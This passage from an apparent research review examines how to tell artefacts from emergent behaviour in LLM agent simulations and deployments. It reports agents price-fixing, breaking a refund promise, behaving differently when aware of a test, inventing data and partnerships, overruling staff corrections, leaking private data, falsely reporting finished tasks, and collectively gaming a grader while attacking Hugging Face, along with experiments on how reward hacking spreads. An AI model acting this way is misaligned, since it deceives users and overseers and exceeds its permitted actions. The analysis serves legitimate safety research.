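An artefact of the setup is a result that comes from the prompt, the tools, the training data or the observer rather than from the interaction under study. Researchers can seldom tell an artefact from emergent behaviour by reading the log alone. Agents that fix prices because they were told to win by any means leave much the same record as agents that start doing so on their own. Researchers therefore have to test each alternative explanation separately. The dispute over the naming game was about one such explanation, the recall of published research. Four others apply to almost every simulation: a hint in the prompt or tools, a misreading by the observer, an agent's awareness of being in a test, and chance.

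### Hints in the prompt and tools

The most direct check is to remove or rename the suspected hint and run the simulation again. If agents in Emergence World still set fires after researchers gave the arson tool a dull name and deleted its description, the description would not explain the fires.

Sometimes an agent's goal is a more likely source of its behaviour than its tools. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, a language model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. AI Engineer (2026) lists its tools, which include sending email, searching the internet, transferring money, restocking the machine and setting prices. None of these tools is meant for forming a cartel, but an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on prices with a rival. According to Radio Royal, the agent was told to do whatever it takes, so a useful comparison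 would keep the tools and make the instruction milder.

Language models can also react strongly to wording that carries no hint. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two copies of the same model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. A player that defected alone earned 5, and its partner got nothing. Every prompt described the agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when this description was a plain paragraph, and 23.0 per cent of the time when the same content was in a bulleted list.

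The table shows the largest change in cooperation, in percentage points, that each kind of rewording produced.

| Model | Format of the agent's description | Wording of the game | Format of the agent's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

Chance could account for Gemini's two smaller figures and for the memory figures of Haiku and DeepSeek. The other changes are statistically significant.

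A researcher can test whether a hint in the prompt causes a behaviour by deleting the hint, but this also changes the prompt's length and layout. If the behaviour disappears, the researcher cannot tell which change was responsible. A third version, which replaces the hint with unrelated text of the same length and layout, would separate the two effects.

Researchers who only count types of action can miss the effect of rewording. In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues simulated 100 social media users with fixed opinions. When they changed the users' descriptions from bullet points to prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action (post, repost, reply or stay silent) in 99.7 per cent of matched cases. But they chose the same person to repost or reply to in only 55.1 per cent. The agents with prose descriptions approached users with different opinions more often, and their network ended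 up less divided by opinion.

Researchers' questions to agents can be part of the setup too. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) ran a public goods game with twelve agents in groups of four. Each agent could contribute up to 10 units per round. In some versions, the researchers asked each agent after every round what others typically gave and what they ought to give, and included the answers in the agent's later prompts. The questions raised average contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 units in all four models tested. Also letting the agents talk or choose partners did not reliably raise contributions further. A researcher who interviews agents during a run therefore needs a matching run without interviews.

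### Human motives in the observer's description

In the nineteenth century, George Romanes studied animal minds by imagining what he would do in the animal's situation. Conwy Lloyd Morgan objected that nobody should explain a behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, include this rule, known as Morgan's canon, among the lessons AI researchers can take from the study of animals.

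*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar lesson from attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Those researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals and relied too heavily on anecdotes. The paper compares their work with current research on whether AI systems "scheme", or covertly pursue goals that their developers did not intend.

Press coverage of Vending-Bench provides a good case for Morgan's canon. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* likened the agent to a "robber baron" that would try whatever it could get away with. A neutral version of the same report might read:

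- The agent agreed with one rival to sell bottled water for $3.
- When another machine ran out of Kit Kats, the agent raised its own Kit Kat price by 75 per cent.
- The agent told a customer that it would refund an expired Snickers bar, and then sent no money.

The rule "charge more when supply is short" is enough to explain the Kit Kat price without greed. AI Engineer reproduces an extract of the agent's reasoning about a $3.50 refund that counts against an oversight, the explanation that the canon would otherwise favour over a decision to cheat. The agent noted that it had promised the money, considered falsely telling the customer that the payment was on its way, called that dishonest, and decided to skip the refund because the sum was too small to matter. It is therefore fair to say that the agent knowingly broke a promise, but the record does not support the character implied by "robber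 baron".

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return of "power-seeking" in Claude Fable 5. One agent planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and wrote that this would make the competitor dependent on it. The agent did plan to gain control over a rival, but controlling the supply was also a way to make money, and agents were scored on the money they made. To find out whether the agent sought power for its own sake, researchers could make control over a rival unprofitable and see whether the agent still pursued it.

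Morgan's canon can also mislead observers, because the simpler explanation is not always true. Asterisk describes how biologists' fear of anthropomorphism led them to deny complex mental abilities that researchers later found in apes, crows, octopuses and honey bees. The primatologist Frans de Waal, whom Cherep and colleagues cite, warned that failing to find an ability does not prove its absence. The canon is even harder to apply to language models, because there is no agreed ranking of their abilities from lower to higher. For a model trained on human writing, continuing a familiar story about a cartel may be simpler than working out why a cartel is profitable.

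Avoiding human terms may be impractical. In Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says that it is extremely hard to discuss one recent incident without them, even though the agents were not human. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the BBC that people naturally use such language because the systems are so complicated, but that describing them as "going rogue" is risky. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that the agents in a case involving Anthropic were doing exactly what people had told them to do. As a compromise, researchers can record the action in neutral terms and put the interpretation in a separate column, so that others can dispute the interpretation without disputing the facts.

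### Awareness of a test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. Recent models are fairly good at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed twelve models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best, so models released since may well do better.

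This experiment measures what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted. Searching the log for remarks such as "this must be a test" would be an unreliable way to measure the latter. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found an internal signal in all six of its models that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness. The strength of the signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. However, artificially strengthening the signal made the models on which this was tried talk more often about being tested.

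The evidence on whether awareness changes behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several findings:

- In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its internal activity made it behave during a test as it did with real users.
- In 2026 Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do.
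- Nayan and colleagues, also in 2026, found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities.

Awareness of being tested can therefore change behaviour, but a remark in the log about a test does not show that it did. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

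Awareness of being in a simulation could also make an agent behave worse or better. Andon Labs suspected that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that its vending business was simulated, and that this contributed to its misconduct. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes the opposite effect in a later model, which sometimes reasoned about what punishments the simulation might contain. One agent declined to fix prices because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules". An agent that refuses only because it expects a penalty might agree when it expects none, yet its refusal would look like honesty in a table of results.

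Hiding a simulation from its agents is difficult, as the island study's early trials showed. Researchers can instead vary what the agents have reason to believe. They could run one population with obvious signs of a test, such as folder names that reveal it, and another without them. They could also tell some populations outright that nobody outside the simulation will be affected. If theft is equally common in every version, the agents' awareness of being tested probably does not explain it.

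A similar comparison can show whether an agent is acting out an assigned character. In Emergence World, researchers could give Flora's role to a different agent, or give Flora no role, and see which agents, if any, still commit arson.

### Chance and the arithmetic of repetition

Suppose that a behaviour occurs in a share p of all runs. The probability that n independent runs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent:

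(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without the behaviour | Upper limit on the share of runs that contain it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

If a behaviour appears in none of n runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on how often it occurs is close to 3/n for large n. If none of the thirteen islanders had ever bowled, bowling could still occur in up to about 21 per cent of such runs. The single published run of Emergence World's Claude town contained no crimes, but that run alone is compatible with crime in as many as 95 per cent of such towns. A reader cannot calculate a tighter limit without knowing the number of unpublished repeat runs.

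A single run is almost as uninformative when the behaviour does appear, because by the same reasoning it rules out only rates below 5 per cent. Researchers can also use this arithmetic to plan how many runs to do. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, they need 29 runs if it occurs in 10 per cent of runs, and 299 if it occurs in 1 per cent.

Comparisons between models also need repeated runs. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of its other business simulations, and NeuronFeed reports 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If both models had the same underlying rate, Fisher's exact test puts the chance of a gap at least this large at about 10 per cent. The difference is suggestive, but twelve runs per model are too few to establish it.

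#### Why agents in one world are not separate runs

The formula requires independent runs, but agents that share a world influence one another. Suppose that in half of all towns one agent starts a fight and the other nine join in, while in the other half nobody fights. A researcher who watches one town has an even chance of seeing ten peaceful agents. If the researcher then treats them as ten independent runs, the formula gives an upper limit of 26 per cent for the share of agents that fight, although the true share is 50 per cent.

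Statisticians express this as an effective number of observations:

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of agents in the world, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' behaviour. Ten agents count as ten observations if ρ is 0, about five if ρ is 0.1, and one if ρ is 1, as in the imaginary towns. Researchers rarely know ρ in advance, so it is safer to treat the whole run as one observation. Ye and colleagues do this, with 30 runs of each version, and Muralidharan and colleagues allow for the dependence within each of their ten runs.

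Repeating a run protects only against chance. If a sentence in the prompt causes a behaviour, a hundred runs with the same sentence will reproduce it. The upper limits in the table likewise apply only to the setup that the researchers repeated.

### Playback experiments and Jevolution

The strongest check is to change the suspected cause and keep everything else the same. Biologists did this with vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for different predators. If a monkey climbs a tree after another monkey's leopard call, it may be responding to the call, or it may have seen the leopard. In a 1980 study, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recorded calls when no predator was present. Leopard calls sent the monkeys into the trees, eagle calls made them look up, and snake calls made them look down, so the calls alone were enough to produce the different responses.

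*Jevolution* (Huang, Hooda and Gupta, 2026) cites this experiment as a precedent for intervening on the messages that artificial agents receive. Its simulated habitat starts with 70 rabbits and 8 wolves. A decision model called Jev controls both species by choosing among the moves that the simulator offers. Rabbits can send three signals, "danger", "food" and "follow", which reach other rabbits nearby and soon expire.

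The researchers prepared six habitats and ran each one twice for 90 seconds from the same starting state, once with signals and once without. With signals on, the average number of rabbits, as a share of the initial 70, was lower by 0.0095, or about two-thirds of a rabbit. The 95 per cent interval for this difference runs from about five fewer rabbits to about four more, so the experiment does not show whether signals help or harm the population.

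Switching the signalling system off also changes more than playing a recorded monkey call does. Sending a signal uses a rabbit's energy, and receiving one can give it new moves to choose from. Switching the system off removes the energy use and the extra moves along with the information. Even a clear difference in rabbit numbers would therefore not have shown that rabbits used the information in the signals. A test closer to playback would insert a "danger" signal when no wolf was near and compare the rabbits that received it with similar rabbits that did not. Huang and colleagues say that tests of this kind, which change only what the receiver gets, are still necessary.

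Jevolution's designers offer it as a system in which other researchers can trace a result back to individual decisions. They do not claim that it has produced a language, since they supplied the vocabulary, or that it shows natural selection, although young rabbits inherit traits such as speed with small random changes. Average speed could rise because faster rabbits leave more offspring, but it could also change through newcomers, mutation or luck. A cluster of rabbits near food is also ambiguous, because rabbits are born near their parents and the simulator adds newcomers beside existing animals.

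Language-model agents are well suited to interventions because much of what influences them is text that a researcher can edit. The island study's changes to memory files were interventions of this kind. Najarro and colleagues add that an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable without other evidence. One way to get that evidence is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes.

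### Which part of the system is responsible?

Once a behaviour has survived these checks, researchers still need to know where it comes from. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* divides the possible sources into two layers. The foundational layer determines what an agent can do, and includes its architecture, memory, attention and internal representations. The modulation layer shapes how the agent uses those abilities, and includes its role, goals, partners, rules and oversight. A behaviour that persists when researchers change the prompt, role and rules probably comes from the foundational layer, while one that shifts with them more likely comes from the modulation layer.

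Experiments are easier to plan with a finer division into model, prompt, memory, partners and rules. The near-total cooperation of GPT-5.2 agents in the prisoner's dilemma illustrates how this division works.

| Part changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0% when a list replaced the paragraph describing the agent |
| Memory | Changing the format of the game's history shifted cooperation by at most 6.2 points |
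| Partners | Against simple programs with fixed strategies, the same change from paragraph to list shifted cooperation by 27.1 points on average, compared with 75.2 against another GPT-5.2 agent |
| Model | For DeepSeek-V3.2, changing the format of the description shifted cooperation by at most 7.7 points |
| Rules | The payoffs and the number of rounds stayed the same, so their contribution is unknown |

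Judging by the table, how much GPT-5.2 agents cooperated depended on the format of the prompt. An observer who had seen only the paragraph version might have reported that they are highly cooperative. The partner also seems to have amplified the effect of the format, probably because two language-model agents respond to each other's defections, while a program that always cooperates does not. DeepSeek agents reacted far less to the format, so the model matters too. The framework allows for such combinations of the two layers, but its simple rule about persistence reveals them only if researchers vary the parts together.

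The framework is also unclear about memory, which it places in the foundational layer but also lists, as "memory states", among the influences on an agent's role. Memory can produce what looks like a personality. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a simulated café with two baristas and a supervisor who causes friction with both. One barista's memory gives extra weight to negative events, and anyone who read only the log could mistake the effect of that setting for a bad temper. The textbook uses the case to show how a single memory setting can greatly change an agent's social behaviour, emotional tone and decisions over time.

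A behaviour that persists through every change may still depend on something nobody varied. Persistence across five prompts is good evidence against a prompt effect, but if all five runs used the same map, the map could still be the cause.

### The case for uncontrolled observation

People who value uncontrolled observation reply that someone must notice a behaviour, such as the islanders' mid-jump throw, before any of these checks can be applied. The history of biology supports this view. Asterisk contrasts behaviourists, who studied simple responses such as pressing a lever for food, with naturalists, who saw much more sophisticated behaviour in the wild. Cherep and colleagues argue for systematic tests, but they end their paper with the ethologist Karl von Frisch's remark that "miraculous worlds may reveal themselves to a patient observer".

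Controls can also remove the conditions that a behaviour needs. The agents that prepared a welcome for Lux had a town hall, shared texts and several days to use them. If researchers reduced the town to a single vote and the preparations disappeared, that would not show that the original episode was an artefact. De Waal's warning about missing abilities applies here too.

This is a strong reason to watch agents before testing them, but it gives little support for trusting the first interpretation. Cherep and colleagues note that reading a small sample of an agent's actions is unreliable and prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever fits an existing belief. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose matching the evidence to the claim. Researchers who only want to suggest a possibility need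 modest evidence, but should still show that their result does not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. To claim why a behaviour occurs, they need to vary the agents, their memory and the rules of interaction. Advice on public policy requires the most thorough checks.

Observers can make later checks much easier by saving the full state of the world, including the agents' memories, at regular intervals. Another researcher could then go back to the hour before a surprising event, change one message or one line of memory, and rerun the world many times from that point.

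## Do the same behaviours appear among agents outside simulations?

Watching agents in the field is the natural way to test whether a simulated finding has external validity, meaning that it holds in other settings. For example, agents that lie about credits in a simulated town may or may not lie to real customers. However, researchers can't save the state of the world and run it again, as they can with a simulation.

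Researchers who observe agents outside simulations have little control over what the agents encounter and usually see each event only once. It can also be hard to tell which actions came from a person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe two agents that seemed to be caught in an endless conversation. Their owner panicked and shut one down. It turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages and getting the agents to write more.

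### The AI Village

The non-profit AI Digest has run the AI Village every weekday since 1 April 2025. It began with four agents working two hours a day and has grown to 27 agents working eight hours a day. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, and Google and GitHub accounts, and they can talk in a group chat. They get a new goal every week or every few weeks, such as raising money for charity or organising an event.

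In *How the AI Village works*, Binksmith describes the loop that runs each agent. The agent receives a prompt with its situation, its memory and the latest chat messages, then chooses one action, such as a click or a message. A server carries out the action and returns a screenshot. Every 40 actions, the agent writes down what to remember and starts a new session. When its memory file grows too long, it has to write a shorter version.

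The staff usually send one message to introduce a goal and up to four more during the week. In the early months, viewers could also write in the chat, where they helped, distracted and sometimes trolled the agents. Binksmith writes that the chat stayed open to viewers until August 2025, but Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that it had closed by July. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity and held an event for 23 people while viewers could still advise them. After the chat closed, they recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed without a control condition, and one agent gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week. These later results are better evidence of what the agents can do by themselves, although much of their audience already followed the Village.

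#### Habits of particular models

| Model | What it kept doing |
|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | Made up data when it could not find any, forgot that the data was made up, and left its goals to work on spreadsheets |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Blamed its own misclicks on broken software and gave up |
| Claude models (Anthropic) | Did best on nearly every goal but exaggerated their results |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Appointed itself leader and misled other agents more often than any other model did |

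Some of these habits are distinctive enough to resemble personality traits. AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* describes o3 ignoring every prompt and filling 856 rows of a master spreadsheet. According to Shaastra, DeepSeek once demanded a status update every 30 seconds from an agent struggling with a video game.

The Village has only one long-running copy of nearly every model, so a habit may come from that copy's memory rather than from the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, recorded its early errors as software faults, and then took each new misclick for another fault. It spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale, and published a plea for help as a "trapped" AI. The island study's Agent 12 probably avoided climbing because of a similar false note. Researchers edited some of the islanders' notes to test their effect, but nobody has done this with Gemini's,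 so Tekofsky leaves open whether a fresh copy would develop the same belief.

A habit that several related models share is less likely to come from a single memory file. Both o3 and GPT-5 neglected their goals to work on spreadsheets, and more than one Claude agent exaggerated. But agents in the same chat can also copy one another, and newer models don't always have the habits of earlier ones. GPT-5.2, for example, has not neglected its goals for spreadsheets.

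#### False claims

The Claude agents' exaggerations reached real people. While promoting a benefits checker and a game, they tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships or users. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

Kozobarich traced one of these claims back to a polite rejection, probably automatic, from the charity Heifer International. The agents took the reply as a sign that their tool was useful and saved this in memory as something to include in future emails. Eventually they were telling people that Heifer's staff were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. The claim could grow this way without any agent planning to lie, because each version started from a summary that left out the uncertainty in the previous one.

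AI Digest searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for planned lies and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. This count is best read as a minimum because the method misses agents that invent facts without first stating an intention to.

#### Coordination

Agents often performed worse when they worked together. When o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event, the other agents treated it as real, and every agent spent more than eight hours searching for it. When AI Digest gave a Village goal to a single agent, it usually did about as well as the whole group.

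Kozobarich records several ways in which groups went wrong:

- *Plans grew until they collapsed.* In five minutes, a proposal for a scavenger hunt became a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and activities timed across 24 time zones. Each addition made sense given the previous one.
- *Agreement replaced evidence.* In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat that it was one, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but the group still lost confidence in them, and the agent that had first noticed the admission apologised.
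- *Agents overruled people.* The agents once spent a day looking for a document that did not exist. When the staff told them so, they took the correction as an attempt to deceive them.
- *Nobody read the archives.* Agents wrote guides and lists of lessons learned, then learned the same lessons again.

Communication also helped at times. In a contest to play the most games, agents announced which games they were winning, and others switched to those games and scored more. When AI Digest repeated the contest without this sharing, the agents stayed with the first game they had found. Few Village findings include such a comparison, and this one supports the idea that the chat changed what the agents did.

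### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. As on Reddit, agents post, comment and vote in communities, which are called "submolts". Many of them also work as personal or coding assistants. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) cites the site's homepage count of more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. At least two in five of the registered agents therefore had no posts, even if no agent posted twice.

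Attention on the site was extremely uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. The average post in that group therefore got about 260 times as many upvotes as the average post outside it. The same paper cites research by Manik, who found that 18.4 per cent of posts contained language urging readers to act. That figure does not measure how often anyone followed these instructions.

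*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) distinguishes real interaction from two patterns of activity that resemble it. Many agents may react to the same popular post without responding to one another, or they may write many posts that hardly anyone answers. The extreme concentration of upvotes on Moltbook fits the first pattern, although human sites also have popular posts.

The choice of network can hide this difference. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) builds one network from agents that took part in the same discussions and another from who commented on whom. If a hundred agents each comment once on a popular post, the first network connects them all to each other, while the second connects them only to the post's author. The second network is therefore better for judging whether agents talk to each other.

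#### How much did people steer?

Papers on Moltbook differ on how much humans take part. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) states that no human users take part in the interaction. *Let There Be Claws* says only that the site limits direct human participation in its interface and that agents "may operate autonomously".

*Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz on an exposed Moltbook database containing millions of API keys, the codes programs use to identify themselves. Wiz called Moltbook a social network that "any human can control". Anyone with an agent's key could in principle post under its name, and readers would have no obvious way to tell.

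People can also steer an agent just by asking it to post. In the *Agents of Chaos* deployment, an agent called Ash disabled its own email program to protect a researcher's secret. Ash then boasted in a Moltbook post about the episode that it could refuse harmful requests even from authority figures. Ash's owner had asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it, so the post was not spontaneous, though the boast seems to have been Ash's own addition.

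Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password, although the person who had shared the password had asked Ash to delete it. That agent appears to have enforced a norm wrongly, but nobody knows whether it acted on its own or because its owner had told it to keep such a list. One case can't establish what share of Moltbook's posts began with a request, but it does show that researchers need the conversation between agent and owner before they call a post emergent.

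### Agents of Chaos

Shapira and colleagues had that conversation because they ran the agents themselves. In February 2026 they set up six agents with OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to memory, messaging and a computer's tools. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

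OpenClaw lets agents act without a request by waking them every half hour to check a list of tasks and by letting them schedule jobs for later. The agents rarely used either feature unless someone told them to, and people initiated most of what they did. One agent kept asking for detailed instructions even after its owner had told it to act on its own. Automatic messages kept the island agents going, which may be why they seem far more independent.

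The paper presents eleven main case studies. The table gives some of the types of failure.

| Type of failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Obeying the wrong person | An agent gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, mostly unrelated to that researcher |
| Leaking private information | An agent refused to reveal an identity number, then passed on the whole email that contained it |
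| Overreacting | Ash disabled its email program to remove one message, which remained on the provider's server |
| Wasting resources | Agents answered simple requests by starting background programs that had no end point |
| Accepting a false identity | An agent took an impostor for its owner and erased its own memory files |
| Giving in to pressure | A researcher rejected one apology after another until an agent agreed to leave the chat server |

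Other cases involve overloaded servers, agents that spread unsafe practices or damaging claims to one another, and replies on political topics that broke off because of the model's provider. Several agents also reported finishing a task when they had not.

Some exchanges between agents went well. Two agents with differently configured computers worked out together how to download research papers, after a person asked one to teach the other. In a deliberate repeat of the endless conversation, Ash and another agent exchanged messages for about an hour, designed a procedure for coordinating, and then stopped on their own. Nobody had asked for the procedure, so it is a better candidate for emergent behaviour than the conversation, which a researcher had set up.

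Shapira and colleagues designed their study to find weaknesses, and one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists, so their results don't show how often the failures occur. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent, which made some failures more likely. But owners who install such software at home may ignore it too.

### Cheating in groups of working agents

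In the most serious field case, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat. They divided up the work of studying the automatic grader and, while doing so, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* adds that OpenAI had not given the agents a way to communicate, so they left notes for one another, which often began as files meant for their own memory.

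Some agents refused to coordinate or to hack. None seems to have alerted a person, partly because the agents worried about social engineering, the use of deception to manipulate people. But OpenAI had given them no instructions or channel for reaching the researchers, so their silence is only weak evidence that agents would hide such a problem if they had a way to report it.

Investigators working with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also found agents that put the group first. One agent wrote "We should obey collective", delayed, and then agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. It followed a request from other agents even though doing so would lower its own score. Some commentators went further and called this sacrifice. Agents in *Agents of Chaos* similarly followed requests from strangers. The METR investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the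 models that had taken part, to read the logs. They did not notice it lying but were not confident that they would have.

#### An experiment on how cheating spreads

A single incident can't show whether agents cheated because others did or because they all faced the same impossible tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, separated these explanations in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents had to write code, but one of the tests was wrong and rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break the instructions by writing code that passed it. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions.

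| What the agents had in front of them | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| Cheats that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

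The rows come from separate experiments, which could explain small differences between them but not a gap as large as the one between 4 and 94 per cent.

Vaid describes the 33 per cent in the second row as spontaneous cheating, but a hint in the prompt caused most of it. The hint was the statement about acceptance, a single sentence on how the grading worked. Of 68 agents working alone with that statement, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such statement. The agents had no example to copy, and cheating broke an explicit rule.

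Agents may have copied the cheat because they took its acceptance as a sign that cheating was allowed, or simply because it showed them code that works. The audit note supports the first explanation, because it reduced copying without changing the code. The second probably matters too, since most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected. Rejecting bad code is therefore only a partial defence if other agents can still read it.

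Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. This fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two warnings. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three more rounds. The planted agent's neighbours made up about 3 per cent of the agents that were free to choose, so most of the first cheats must have started elsewhere. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On a second programming problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

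The behaviour also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen a cheat accepted. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Neither result is enough to call one company's models honest in general.

### Comparing simulated and field behaviour

| Finding in a simulation | What happened outside | How well they match |
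|---|---|---|
| A false note kept an islander from climbing | Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes about broken software kept it from working | Well, though nobody tested the effect of Gemini's notes |
| Evolving programs exploited faults in their scoring | OpenAI's agents tried to trick their grader | Well, though the agents also reasoned about the grader |
| Agents in Emergence World 2 accepted false claims and voted to "kill" one of their own | Village agents believed in o3's contact list and voted out an agent that had a technical fault | Well |
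| A phishing attack misled agents in the same simulation | An impostor misled an agent in *Agents of Chaos* | Well, but researchers planned both |
| Agents developed jargon that outsiders could not follow | A METR employee wrote that OpenAI's agents had their own dialect | Possibly, but this rests on one person's description |
| Populations agreed on a name, and small minorities could change it | One cheat spread through teams | Partly, because a cheat also raises an agent's score |
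| Agents committed arson and assault, and whole populations died | Nothing similar | The field agents had no such tools and did not need food |

The closest matches concern memory, false beliefs and scoring. These behaviours depend on agents reading text that they or others have written, or on a score that a researcher has designed. Such text and scores exist both inside and outside simulations.

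Some evidence also suggests that Claude models behave similarly inside and outside simulations. Claude agents committed no crimes in their simulated town but lied about their credits. In the Village, they refused to use a chess program in a tournament where other agents used one, but they invented partnerships. In both settings, they mostly followed the rules of the activity but made false claims that helped them get what they wanted. The similarity is suggestive, but the two projects used different Claude models and counted different things.

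The cheating experiments also seem to strengthen Emergence AI's claim that behaviour spreads from one agent to another. Akkil told Shaastra that an agent that gets a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads the same way. Retaliation could explain much of the crime in the simulated town, but Vaid's agents had nobody to retaliate against, and many still copied what they saw.

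Field observations can also disagree. OpenAI's agents turned to desperate methods when given impossible tasks, but Village agents told to reduce global poverty did not. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* suggests that the Village agents stayed calm because nobody rewards or selects them for success. A poverty project can also partly succeed, whereas an impossible security test can only end in failure or cheating. The same post lists many similarities between the two groups, but acknowledges that its Village observations were picked to fit an already known incident.

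Several behaviours seen in the field have no counterpart in the simulations described earlier. Village agents rejected a correction from the people who ran their world and emailed invented claims to strangers. Agents in *Agents of Chaos* gave an owner's private messages to someone else. These behaviours all involve people, and the simulated worlds contained almost none. A town with ten agents and no owners, customers or bystanders can show how agents treat each other, but not how they treat people.

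## Can these observations predict what more capable agents will do?

Developers replace their models every few months, so a catalogue of agent behaviour soon describes models that few people still use. The catalogue is much more useful if it also helps researchers predict what the next models will do, or what will happen when far more agents work together. Researchers disagree about whether simulated populations can help them do this.

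### The case for large experiments

Soto (2024), in *The need for multi-agent experiments*, urges researchers to start running experiments that approximate a whole society with many AI systems. Soto argues that AI's effect on society depends both on which agents people deploy and on how those agents interact with one another and with everything else. Alignment researchers have traditionally focused on the agents and paid less attention to their interactions.

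Mathematical theory can cover some of this, but Soto expects important dynamics to appear only at scale and in detailed settings, which simple models leave out. The Harvard populations, for example, died out far less often in large worlds. Armed forces have used wargames for similar reasons for more than a century. Simulations of AI have an advantage over wargames because they can contain the same models that people will deploy, while a wargame needs officers to stand in for the enemy.

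Soto suggests several experiments. One would test whether everyone benefits when agents can make more credible promises, given that agents make mistakes. Another would examine how readily a model should refuse requests, depending on the number and skill of malicious users. A third would look for small changes to an agent's character that improve the welfare of the whole group, and check whether they still work when only a minority of agents have them.

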